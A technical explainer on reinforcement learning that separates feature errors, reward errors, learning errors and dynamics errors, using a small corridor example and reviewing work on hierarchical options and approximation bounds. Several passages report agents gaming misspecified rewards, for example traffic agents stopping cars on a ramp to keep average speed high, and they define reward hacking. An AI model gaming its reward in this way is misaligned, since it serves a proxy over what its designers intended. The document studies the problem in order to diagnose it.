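# Feature errors and reward errors in reinforcement learning, and what hierarchical abstraction does about each

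## Planning problems, features and options

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A designer supplies the reward and a description of each situation, which the agent uses to choose its actions. The description may leave out information the agent needs to act well, or the reward may encourage the wrong behaviour. In papers from 2014 to 2018, the computer scientists Mankowitz, Mann, Tamar and Mannor proposed to correct such faults with hierarchy, in which an upper-level rule chooses among actions that last many steps. Assessing this proposal requires some technical concepts, most of them standard.

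### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each discrete time step, the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then returns a reward, a single number, and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that affects the future.

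A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the tenth reward in the sequence counts for about 39% of its value. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. Many tasks end, and one run from start to finish is called an episode. If episodes have a maximum length, the return cannot grow without limit, so the designer may set γ to 1 and add the rewards without discounting.

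The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from there. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state under a policy is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might choose and their possible outcomes. This gives one equation per state, and together the equations determine all the values. A policy is optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every state, and a finite Markov decision process always has at least one optimal policy. For an optimal policy, the equations take a maximum over actions instead of an average. Planning means computing a good policy from a model of the rewards and transition probabilities, while learning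 means finding one from experience.

### The corridor world

The running example has five cells. A, B and C lie in a row, D lies above C, and the goal G lies above D. The agent starts in A and has two actions. "Right" moves it from A to B and from B to C; "up" moves it from C to D and from D to G. Any other move leaves it where it is. Each step gives a reward of −1, even if the agent doesn't move. Reaching G adds 10 and ends the episode. The episode also ends after 100 steps if the agent has not reached G. Rewards are not discounted.

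We can find the best values by applying the Bellman equation backwards from the goal. The last step, from D, subtracts 1 for the move and adds 10 for reaching the goal, so D is worth 9. C is one step further away, so it is worth 8, and the value keeps falling by 1 with each further step down the corridor.

| Cell | "Right" leads to | "Up" leads to | Best action | Value under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
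| A | B | A | right | 6 |
| B | C | B | right | 7 |
| C | C | D | up | 8 |
| D | D | G | up | 9 |

The best policy goes right, right, up, up. This takes 4 steps, for a return of 10 − 4 = 6. Each extra move lowers the return by 1, and an agent that never reaches the goal gets a return of −100.

This is the intended reward, which scores behaviour as the designer wants. Later sections change the features first and then the reward.

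The condition that the policy has no access to the clock needs explaining. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that when episodes stop after a fixed number of steps, the time remaining is strictly part of the state. A policy without a clock cannot distinguish situations that differ only in the time left. In their simplest example, the agent may stay put for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. A policy that has no clock and must always make the same choice can do no better than stay put.

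In the corridor world, leaving out the clock does no harm if the policy can tell the cells apart. The best action in each cell is the same at any time, and once too few steps remain to reach G, all actions are equally good. Leaving out the clock matters when the cells look alike. The example would then test nothing if the policy could count steps, because it could reach G by going right on the first two steps and up on the next two, without any information about its location.

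### Features and what they hide

For five cells the agent can keep a table with one entry per cell. For a robot with continuous sensor readings it cannot. Designers then describe each state by features, which are numbers computed from the state, and replace the table by a formula with adjustable weights. In the linear case the estimated value is a weighted sum of the features:

V(s) ≈ w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … + wₙxₙ(s)

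There are usually far fewer weights than states, so adjusting a weight to fit one state shifts the estimates for many others. Experience in one state then carries over to states the agent has never visited, which is a large part of the appeal, but with so few weights the estimates cannot all be right.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the error that coarse features introduce with a random walk over 1,000 numbered states. At each step the walker jumps to a random state up to 100 places to either side, until it falls off the left end for a reward of −1 or the right end for +1. The true values rise from left to right in nearly a straight line. The learner had only ten features, each marking a block of 100 neighbouring states. After 100,000 episodes the learned values formed a staircase, flat within each block. Each block's value depended on how often the walker visited the states in it. The walker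 visited state 100 more than three times as often as state 1, so the estimate for the leftmost block was closer to the true value of state 100 than to that of state 1.

Policies can use features in the same way. A common form gives each action a preference, h(s, a), which is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and makes the action's probability proportional to exp h(s, a). If two states have the same features for every action, they have the same preferences, and so the same action probabilities, whatever the weights. Training therefore cannot teach the policy to go right in one of these states and up in the other. Sutton and Barto note more generally, for value functions, that if the formula cannot depend on some aspect of the state, that aspect might as well be unobservable.

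The representable policies are those that the given features and parameters can express. Sutton and Barto give a small example of how much can be lost when the good policies are not among them. It is also a corridor, with three cells before the goal and a reward of −1 per step. "Left" and "right" work normally in the first and third cells but swap their effects in the second. An agent that knew its cell would choose right, left, right and finish with a return of −3. If the features make all three cells look the same, an agent that always chooses right moves back and forth between the first two cells forever, and one that always chooses left never leaves the first. The best representable policy chooses at random, picking right with a probability of about 0.59 at every step, and its average return is about −11.6.

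This can also happen when states have different features. Suppose that agent's features are its cell number (1, 2 or 3) and a constant. A linear preference for right over left can change sign only once along the row, but the solution of right, left, right needs two changes. The policy therefore cannot express the solution, even though it can distinguish the cells.

The loss has no general upper bound. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, using two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and leads to the other state, while the other action gives −R and changes nothing. The rewarded action differs between the two states. An agent that can tell the states apart receives R at every step. One that must always take the same action receives R at most once and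 −R at every step after that. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the first agent's return is 10 and the second's is −8 at best, while tossing a coin at each step gives 0 on average. The gap between the first two is 2γR/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as R increases. Singh and colleagues also showed that, under such limits on what the agent can distinguish, a single policy that is best from every state may not exist. Raising the value of one observation can lower the value of another, so "the best representable policy" has a definite meaning only once the designer has fixed where episodes start. In the corridor world they start in A.

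Designers still have reasons to use few features. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2016), in *Iterative Hierarchical Optimization for Misspecified Problems (IHOMP)*, mention the risk of overfitting, limits on memory and computing time, and sensors that cost too much. In their example, an agent must cross an S-shaped region from the bottom left corner to a goal at the top right, but its state representation permits only straight-line movement. The corridor world is similar but much smaller, with a single bend.

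### Options

Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds decisions that last longer than one step. Its most widely used formalism comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who call such an extended course of action an option. An option has three components:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
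- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example is an option for opening a door. It can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. An ordinary action is also an option that always stops after one step. In the basic version, the stopping rule depends only on the current state. The framework also allows options that stop after a set number of steps, such as twenty, which requires counting the steps since the option began. Mankowitz and colleagues use a simpler definition, with no initiation set and a stopping rule that always gives a yes or no.

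The inter-option policy sits above the options and chooses which one to run based on the current state. In the simplest scheme, the chosen option keeps control until it stops, and then the inter-option policy chooses again. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), calls this scheme call-and-return. A flat policy, by contrast, is a single parameterised policy that the agent uses in every state.

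Looked at only at the moments of choice, the task is no longer an ordinary Markov decision process, because one decision may take two steps and the next one fifty. It is a semi-Markov decision process, in which the duration of each decision is random. Sutton and colleagues prove that any Markov decision process with any fixed set of options yields one, provided that each option runs until it stops. The reason is short: the option and the state in which it starts together determine the probabilities of where it will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect. The Bellman equation therefore carries over, with options in place of actions:

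V(s) = maxₒ [ r(s, o) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, o) is the expected discounted reward collected while option o runs. The term p(s′ | s, o) is the probability that the option ends in s′, with each possible duration of k steps weighted by γᵏ, so no separate γ appears.

In the corridor world, two options are enough to reach G. "Go right until C" can start in A or B. From A, it takes two steps and ends in C, with a total reward of −2. "Go up until G" can start in C or D. From C, it takes two steps, with a total reward of −2 + 10 = 8. The value of C is therefore 8 and the value of A is −2 + 8 = 6, the same as before, but the agent now makes two decisions from A instead of four.

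The saving grows with the size of the problem. Sutton and colleagues tested it in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three. They supplied eight options, each taking the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. They first put the goal in a hallway and computed values by sweeping repeatedly through all the states. Accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep with single moves, but reached every state after two sweeps with the hallway options. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the task because none of them stops there. The task could be solved again once they added the single moves back in.

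A restricted set of options can exclude the best policy. For an agent with a full table, options also can't make a better policy available, because, as both Sutton and colleagues and Klissarov and colleagues point out, the agent can reach the same returns with single actions. The benefit of options for such an agent is speed. Options do have an advantage over merging states, because a plan built from correct option models is certain to achieve its computed value. Sutton and colleagues observe that planning methods that abstract over states generally lack this guarantee, even with correct models.

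Options can let an agent with poor features take different actions in two cells with identical features, whether a designer writes the options by hand or an algorithm learns them from data. This is possible because, while an option runs, the next action depends on the option as well as on the state. For example, picking up an object and putting it down may take a robot's arm through the same position but require opposite movements there. The two cells can receive different actions as long as a different option is running in each and something other than those features started the right one.

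## Telling feature errors from reward errors

Options can sometimes make up for missing features. Whether they can also make up for a wrong reward depends partly on what counts as one, and the papers that propose options as a fix use their terms inconsistently.

The distinction comes from *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2016), a paper about simulated soccer that divides "model misspecification" into feature-based and reward-based kinds. In the feature-based kind, the agent performs poorly because it has a "limited, sub-optimal feature set", perhaps due to too little memory or the designer's poor choice of features. In the reward-based kind, the designer got the shaping reward wrong, for example by misunderstanding the task. A shaping reward is an extra reward for intermediate steps, such as dribbling towards the goal, that guides a learner before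 it has ever scored. The paper says that earlier work had used skills (its word for options) only against the feature-based kind, and presents its own method as the first to use them against the reward-based kind.

Each definition is a single clause. Neither sets a standard for poor performance, and a case could fit both.

### A term with several meanings

The IHOMP paper by Mankowitz and colleagues, which appeared earlier the same year, defines a "misspecified problem" in two ways. In the abstract, a problem is misspecified when the representation cannot express any policy with acceptable performance, which is a feature error. In the introduction, a problem is misspecified when the best solution to the problem description is inadequate in the real task. The second definition would also cover a wrong reward or wrong transition probabilities, since both are part of the description, but the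 paper deals only with the state representation.

IHOMP trains one option for each region of the state space. Its convergence theorem depends on the "misspecification error", the largest gap in any region between the performance of the trained option and that of the best possible policy there. An option may fall short because the features cannot express a better one or because the training algorithm did not find it, and the error does not distinguish between these causes.

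*Adaptive Skills Adaptive Partitions (ASAP)* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2016) presents a method for learning options and their regions together. It calls a model misspecified if its skills and the policy that chooses among them are unsatisfactory. This definition describes the agent's current solution, so an untrained agent with perfect features would count as misspecified, even though ordinary training would fix the problem.

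*Situationally Aware Options* (Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor, 2017) dropped the reward-based category but kept the feature-based one. It reported the same soccer scores as the 2016 paper, but described them as an escape from "bad local optima" caused by poor reward shaping. *Learning Robust Options* (Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues, 2018) used "model misspecification" to cover both limited features and uncertain transition probabilities, and acknowledged in a footnote that other forms exist. It also extended the feature-based category to neural networks, which compute their own features from raw input and may learn poor ones.

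Theorists outside this group tend to use "misspecification" more narrowly. In *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021), the misspecification error adds a term to the bound on the agent's loss, and that term remains however much data the agent collects. This is close to a feature error, because an agent that cannot express the answer cannot learn it from more experience.

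### Three gaps

A more exact version starts from the loss that the designer cares about. Let J(π) be the intended return that policy π can expect from the start of an episode, and consider four policies:

- π\*, the best of all policies for the intended reward;
- π_F, the best representable policy for the intended reward;
- π_R, the best representable policy for the specified reward;
- π_L, the policy the agent actually learned.

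The total loss is then a sum of three differences:

J(π\*) − J(π_L) = [J(π\*) − J(π_F)] + [J(π_F) − J(π_R)] + [J(π_R) − J(π_L)]

The brackets are, in order, the feature gap, the reward gap and the learning gap. The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. Theorists often split losses this way. For example, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) divides the loss of a policy learned from a fixed dataset into spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimisation error.

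The feature gap cannot be negative, because the best of all policies is at least as good as the best representable one. The reward gap cannot be negative either, because π_F has the highest intended return of any representable policy, and π_R is representable. The learning gap can be negative, because π_R is best by the specified return, and a policy with a lower specified return may have a higher intended return.

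Suppose the designer of the corridor world makes a sign error, so that each step gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. The specified return is now 4 + 10 = 14 for walking straight to G and 100 for staying away from G for all 100 steps. A fully trained agent therefore never reaches the goal, and its intended return is −100. An untrained agent that picks its moves by tossing a coin needs two tosses on average for each of the four moves, or eight steps, so its intended return is 10 − 8 = 2. If the features identify every cell, the feature gap is 0, the reward gap is 6 − (−100) = 106, and the untrained agent's learning gap is −100 − 2 = −102, which add up to a total loss of only 4.

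The effect also occurs in less contrived settings. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small decision problems with pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxy progressively harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell. They also derived an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains why optimisation pressure matters by modelling a learned reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious component. The harder the system optimises this sum, the more the spurious component can dominate what it selects.

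Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately wrong rewards in four simulated environments. With five of these, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the agents were rewarded for high average speed, although the true aim was a short average commute. Agents with small networks learned to merge onto the highway, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This kept highway traffic fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

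If several representable policies tie for the highest specified return, the reward gap depends on which of them counts as π_R. The cautious choice is the one with the lowest intended return. The reward gap also depends on the features, because it compares only representable policies. The same wrong reward may therefore be harmful with one set of features but not with another.

Reward error can also be defined by single steps rather than by the policy it selects. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) says that reward hacking occurs if the specified reward is far above the intended reward for some state and action. The corridor world shows two problems with this definition. If the designer raises the bonus for reaching G from 10 to 1,000, the specified reward is far too high on the last step, but the best policy stays the same and nothing is lost. If the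 designer instead sets the bonus to −200, the specified reward is nowhere too high, but the agent stays away from G because reaching it has a specified return of −204 at best, compared with −100 for staying away. The paper also measures a policy's misalignment by the average difference between the two rewards on the steps the policy takes. This measure is zero for an agent that never enters G, because the agent never takes the one step on which the rewards differ.

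Telling the two errors apart matters in practice because a method that copes with one may be vulnerable to the other. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* for two ways of training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the judgements and then optimises the language model's policy for that reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the judgements directly. The analysis assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation. If only the policy is too limited to express the best behaviour, RLHF still finds the best representable policy, while DPO may not. If only the reward model is too limited to express the true reward, DPO finds the best policy, while RLHF may not. If both are too limited, neither method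 is better in general. A limited reward model causes a reward error for the policy, although the source of that error is a limited representation.

### Errors in the dynamics

The three gaps do not cover an error that arises when the agent plans or trains in a model of its environment. Mankowitz and colleagues give the example of a two-link robot arm that must lift a box. A policy trained on a model with one arm length may fail on an arm of another length, though the task is the same. The model may also be wrong because someone estimated it from a small amount of noisy data or simplified it on purpose.

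To include this dynamics error, let π_M be the representable policy that is best for the specified reward in the planning model. The difference J(π_R) − J(π_L) then splits in two:

J(π_R) − J(π_L) = [J(π_R) − J(π_M)] + [J(π_M) − J(π_L)]

The first bracket is the dynamics gap, and the second is the rest of the learning gap. All four returns are returns in the real environment. If the specified reward is the intended one, no representable policy beats π_R, so the dynamics gap cannot be negative. If the reward is wrong, the gap can be negative, because a faulty model may lead the agent away from a harmful optimum.

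Suppose the planner's model of the corridor world is wrong, and in it "up" leads from B straight to D. The best plan is then right, up, up, with a return of 7 in the model. In the real corridor, "up" leaves the agent in B. Since the policy doesn't take the time step into account, it chooses "up" there until the episode ends, for a return of −100. The features and the reward are both correct. An agent that learned by trial and error in the real corridor would avoid this problem, because it would discover that the shortcut does not exist.

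### A diagnostic

In a large problem, nobody knows π\*, π_F or π_R, so nobody can calculate the gaps. But each gap depends on something the designer can change, so they can make one change at a time, retrain the agent, and see whether the intended return rises.

| Change | Error it points to if the intended return rises | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Add features or parameters | Feature error | A larger network may simply be easier to train |
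| Train on the intended reward | Reward error | The old reward may have had the right optimum but trapped the learner |
| Train longer or with a better algorithm | Learning error | Under a wrong reward or in a wrong model, better training may lower the intended return |
| Correct the planning model | Dynamics error | Under a wrong reward, a better model may lower the intended return |

It makes sense to correct the reward first and the planning model second. If the reward is right but the model is faulty, the learning gap can still be negative. In the shortcut example, the best plan under the faulty model has a real return of −100, while an agent that tosses a coin gets 2, so better planning makes things worse. Once both the reward and the model are right, only the feature gap and the learning gap remain, and neither can be negative. Reducing one then raises the intended return, provided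 the other does not grow. When the reward is wrong, a useful feature may look useless or harmful. In an epidemic simulation, Pan and colleagues gave the agent better information by testing more of the population for infection. Its specified return showed no clear change, and its true return fell slightly, because the specified reward left out the political cost of restrictions.

A designer who could write down the intended reward would probably have used it. But people can often score a finished episode without a formula for rewarding each step, and those scores are enough to measure the intended return. Training on them is harder because they arrive only at the end of the episode, so an agent may do worse after switching to them from the old reward, even though the old reward was wrong.

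Another test takes less work because it needs no retraining, only a second policy that is known to be good. Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* describes this test for a model helicopter. The helicopter's controller was trained in a simulator to minimise a cost function, but it flies worse than a human pilot. If the controller flies well in the simulator but not in reality, the problem is in the simulator. Otherwise, the designer compares the costs of the two flights. If the pilot's cost is lower, the cost function ranks the flights correctly, but the learning algorithm failed to minimise it. If the pilot's cost is no lower, the problem is in the cost function, because it does not assign a lower cost to the better flight.

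This test separates reward errors from the rest quite well, but it is less good at separating feature errors from learning errors, since the pilot may react to things that the controller's features leave out. In that case no algorithm could have matched the pilot, yet the test would still indicate a learning error. Adding features is the natural next step, but an improvement would not prove that the original features were inadequate. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) studied sources of error in a common family of value-learning methods separately, using oracles that supply exact quantities a learner normally has to estimate. It found that large networks make learning more stable, so a bigger network may help even where the smaller one could already express a good policy.

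### Hard cases

A shaping reward can preserve the optimal policy and still trap the learner in a local optimum. The soccer experiment behind the term "reward-based misspecification" appears to be an example. An agent trained in the ordinary way collected small rewards for dribbling and moving to the ball, but rarely scored. Mankowitz and colleagues report an average reward of −0.3 for this agent and 6.3 for their own, which scored often. Both figures use the same engineered reward, which therefore ranked the two agents correctly and is not at fault by Ng's test. If the ordinary agent could have expressed the better policy, its failure is a learning error, and the 2017 description in terms of local optima is more accurate. A different shaping reward might still have been the easiest remedy, because the gaps show where the loss arises, which may not be the easiest place to fix it.

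A new reward can make up for missing features. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird that searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. Whenever it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The bird could see the worm only when standing on it, and it planned as if its observations were the full state. With the designer's reward of 1 per worm, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.0060 it would have eaten by moving at random. The researchers then searched for a better reward and found one that gave some weight to eating and much more to actions the bird had not taken recently in its current location. With this reward, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.1153 for an agent that kept track of where the worm could still be.

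Changing the reward helped a lot, even though the original reward was exactly what the designer wanted. The new reward worked because it depended on the bird's history, which added information that the observations lacked. An improvement from a new reward is therefore evidence of a reward error only if the new reward is closer to the intended one.

The feature gap compares the agent with a policy that sees the whole state without penalty. If getting information reduces the reward, part of this gap is unavoidable, whatever the design. Suppose the agent in the corridor world can learn its location only by reading a sensor, and each reading subtracts 1 from its return. If it reads the sensor before each of its four moves, its return falls from 6 to 2, the same as for the agent that tosses a coin. The intended reward should include this penalty, and the best policy overall should be subject to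 it too.

A sensor may be too expensive for the finished product or too slow for real-time control. The designer can still run the diagnostic by fitting the sensor in a laboratory or supplying its reading in a simulator. If the return rises, the agent was missing information, and the designer needs a remedy that doesn't rely on the sensor.

Mankowitz and colleagues trained one deep network, with three hidden layers of 128 units each, to balance a pole on a cart and to swing up a two-link arm. The network typically alternated between poor solutions to the two tasks. They classed this as feature-based misspecification, meaning that the network had learned poor features. When they gave each task its own copy of the last hidden layer, the network learned both tasks.

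Whether this failure is a feature error or a learning error depends on what is treated as fixed. If the features are whatever the trained network computes, no policy built on them was good enough, so this is a feature error. If only the network's architecture is fixed, the representable policies include everything that some setting of the weights can express. If one setting handles both tasks, the algorithm failed to find it, so this is a learning error. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two, because the extra layer both added parameters and kept the tasks from overwriting each other's weights. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that other changes to the network might also have improved its performance. A direct test would be to train the original network to imitate a good policy for each task. If it could imitate both, it had enough capacity and the problem was in the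 training.

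## Why missing features make planning fail

Suppose the designer of the corridor world removes every feature. The agent then knows nothing about its cell, and its policy comes down to one number, the probability p of going right, which applies everywhere. An event with probability p takes 1/p steps on average to happen. The agent needs two moves to the right and then two moves up, so the average length of an episode is

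steps = 2/p + 2/(1 − p)

A higher p gets the agent through A and B sooner but keeps it longer in C and D. With p = 0.9, an episode takes about 22 steps and the return is about −12. The best choice is p = 1/2, which is the same as tossing a coin, so the episode again takes 8 steps and the return is 2. (The formula ignores the 100-step limit, but at p = 1/2 the chance of reaching it is about 1 in 10²⁵.) The optimal return is 6, so the feature gap is 4, and training cannot close it.

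### How value errors grow

Many planning methods don't search over policies directly. They estimate how good each action is and then take the action with the highest estimate, which makes the policy "greedy" with respect to the estimates. In the corridor, the true value of an action is the return from taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

| Cell | Value of "right" | Value of "up" |
|---|---|---|
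| A | 6 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 9 |

A planner without features has only one estimate for "right" and one for "up". If it uses the column averages, which are both 7, it is never off by more than 2. But the two estimates tie, so a planner that breaks ties by a fixed rule takes the same action in every cell and gets a return of −100.

If the rule favours "right", the agent gets stuck in C, where going right is only 1 worse than going up, and repeats that mistake until the episode ends. It loses 1 on each of 96 wasted steps and 10 on the step that puts G out of reach, 106 in total. The missing features account for only 4 of this. The other 102 is a learning gap, because the agent could have avoided that loss with the same features by tossing a coin.

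Discounting limits how much a repeated mistake can cost. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier bound by Bertsekas on this cost. Let V\* be the optimal value function and V̂ an estimate that is nowhere off by more than e. The greedy policy picks the action a with the largest

r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′)

Using V\* instead of V̂ in this expression changes the total for each action by at most γe. The greedy action looked at least as good as the best one, so its true total can be lower by at most 2γe. That is the most that a single decision can cost. Afterwards the agent is in a new state, where it may lose as much again, discounted by γ. If L is the largest loss from any starting state, then

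L ≤ 2γe + γL, and so L ≤ 2γe / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 18e, and with γ = 0.99 it is at most 198e. Singh and Yee also extended the bound to Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions instead of states. The factor in that bound is 2/(1 − γ), or 200 at γ = 0.99.

Singh and Yee presented the bound as encouraging for approximation because it shows that small errors cannot make the policy arbitrarily bad. But the guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. The bound improves on that limit only if e is below about 0.5, which means estimating every value to within half a percent of its range.

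A two-state example reaches the bound exactly, although the bound is loose for many problems and the course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* describe it as probably loose. In state X, the agent can leave for state Y with a reward of 0, or stay with a reward of −2γe. All rewards in Y are 0, so both states have a true value of 0. Suppose the estimate is e too high for X and e too low for Y. Leaving then appears to be worth −γe, and so does staying, since −2γe + γe = −γe. If the planner breaks the tie in favour of staying, the agent receives −2γe on every step forever, a total discounted loss of 2γe/(1 − γ). As in the corridor, the damage comes from an error that keeps the agent in the state where the error occurs.

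### Inherent Bellman error

The bound takes the estimate V̂ as given, but the planner first has to compute it. A standard method, value iteration, starts with any estimate and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to it. Write TV for the result of one such update:

(TV)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

With a table, the planner can store TV exactly. With features, it has to replace TV by a value function that the features can express, and each replacement may introduce an error. The inherent Bellman error is the largest error that the planner may be forced to make in this way. If F is the set of all value functions that the features can express, it is

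ε_B = max over V in F of [ min over V′ in F of [ maxₛ | V′(s) − (TV)(s) | ] ]

Suppose the planner always picks the closest available V′. Each exact update multiplies the distance to V\* by at most γ, and replacing the result with V′ adds at most ε_B. After many rounds, the estimate is within ε_B/(1 − γ) of V\*. Putting this into the Singh and Yee bound gives a loss of at most 2γε_B/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800ε_B at γ = 0.99. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors that build up during planning, and the other from mistakes the agent repeats while acting.

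A small inherent Bellman error requires more than features that can express V\*. Suppose the corridor has a single feature x, equal to each cell's optimal value, which is 6, 7, 8 and 9 in A to D. The estimate is V(s) = w·x(s), which is exactly right when w = 1. If value iteration starts at w = 0, one update gives −1 in A, B and C, and 9 in D. The best choice of w for fitting these values, 8/17, is still off by about 4.8 in both C and D, so the inherent Bellman error is at least that large.

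In this case the planner still succeeds. Over successive rounds, w rises from 0 to 0.47, 0.72 and 0.85, and it converges to 1. A small inherent Bellman error guarantees a good result, but planning can still succeed when the error is large.

### How much error can a learner tolerate?

Good features may not be enough to solve very large problems efficiently, even though neither bound depends on the number of states. A planner that doesn't know the rewards must learn the weights from samples, and Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that it may need exponentially many.

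The hard problem is a tree in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two branches. One of the final positions gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. A tree with 20 levels has 524,288 final positions. An agent with no other information has to try half of them on average, or about 262,000, to find the reward.

Du and colleagues then give the agent features that seem good. Each state gets a vector of length 1, and any two vectors are almost perpendicular, with an inner product between −ε and ε. Suppose the weights at each level equal the vector of the state on the path to the reward. The estimate is then 1 for that state, which is correct, and within ε of the correct value of 0 for every other state at that level. Such weights exist wherever the reward is. For the 20-level tree and ε = 0.1, about 11,100 features are enough to cover more than a million states, and vectors drawn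 at random usually work.

These features don't help the agent find the reward, because they would be the same if the reward were somewhere else. The agent still has to try about 262,000 final positions. In general, with d features, finding a policy within 1/2 of the best with 90% probability takes a number of episodes at least proportional to the smallest of three quantities: the number of states, 2ᴴ for a tree of H levels, and exp(dε²/16).

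The features can represent the best policy in the tree, since acting greedily on the right weights leads straight to the reward, so the whole difficulty is in learning. Du and colleagues showed this more sharply in a second theorem, where the features can express the best policy exactly and by a clear margin, but the agent still needs exponentially many episodes. A simple version without the margin needs only one feature, equal to +1 for one branch and −1 for the other, with a separate weight at each level. The signs of the weights can describe any path through the tree, but the feature gives the agent no information about which path is right. A modest number of expert demonstrations would be enough for the agent to learn it.

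Two replies from November 2019 reduced the problem to a bandit problem, a single decision in which the agent tries actions one at a time to find a good one. Features describe each action, and a linear formula in those features approximates its reward to within ε.

Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, traced the difficulty to features that carry no information. Given enough features, even random ones can approximate any reward function of this kind fairly well, so a small error proves that the features are useful only if there are few of them. If ε√d is at most 1/100, where ε is the error and d is the number of features, their algorithm finds an action within 1/4 of the best after a number of trials that does not depend on how many actions there are. With 100 features and ε = 0.001, about 2,800 trials are enough. In the 20-level tree, ε√d is about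 10.5, far above the 1/100 limit. Adding more random features wouldn't change this, because their error falls only in proportion to 1/√d.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that the number of trials an agent needs depends on how accurate its answer must be. The paper's algorithm tests a small set of actions, chosen so that their features cover all directions well, and fits a linear formula to the results. The measured rewards can deviate from the formula by up to ε, and extending the fit to untested actions can magnify those deviations by a factor of about √d. The algorithm therefore finds an action whose reward is within a constant multiple of ε√d of the best. For some sets of features, reducing the error to nearly ε requires exponentially many trials.

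With 1,000 features, the agent may need about 18 trillion trials to guarantee an action within 2ε of the best. About 7,700 trials are enough to guarantee one within 92ε, however many actions there are. But when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the 92ε guarantee is meaningful only if ε is below about 0.011.

The factor √d does not arise in ordinary prediction, where a learner's score is its average error on data like its training data. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the average squared error in that setting approaches the order of ε² as the data grow. A planner instead looks for the action with the highest estimate, which may well be one whose estimate is much too high.

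The results also differ in how the agent can gather information. Du and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can only act and observe what happens. With a generative model, it can choose any state and action and sample the outcome, as in a simulator that can start anywhere. With known transitions, it also knows where every action leads, but not the rewards.

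| Result | Access assumed | What the features approximate | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, first theorem | Known transitions | Action values of every policy | Exponentially many episodes if the error is at least of order √(H/d) |
| Van Roy and Dong | One decision, rewards without noise | Rewards | Few trials if ε√d is small |
| Lattimore and colleagues, bandits | One decision, with or without noise | Rewards | Few trials if an error of order ε√d is acceptable |
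| Lattimore and colleagues, many steps | Generative model | Action values of every policy | Loss of order ε√d/(1 − γ)² |

A lower bound is stronger if it holds even for an agent with a lot of access to the environment. Du and colleagues allow the most access, so their result also covers agents with less, and the difficulty cannot come from not knowing how to get around the environment. A positive result is stronger if it requires less access. Lattimore and colleagues rely on a simulator that can start in any state their algorithm chooses, and they left open whether an agent that has to keep its losses low while it learns could do as well.

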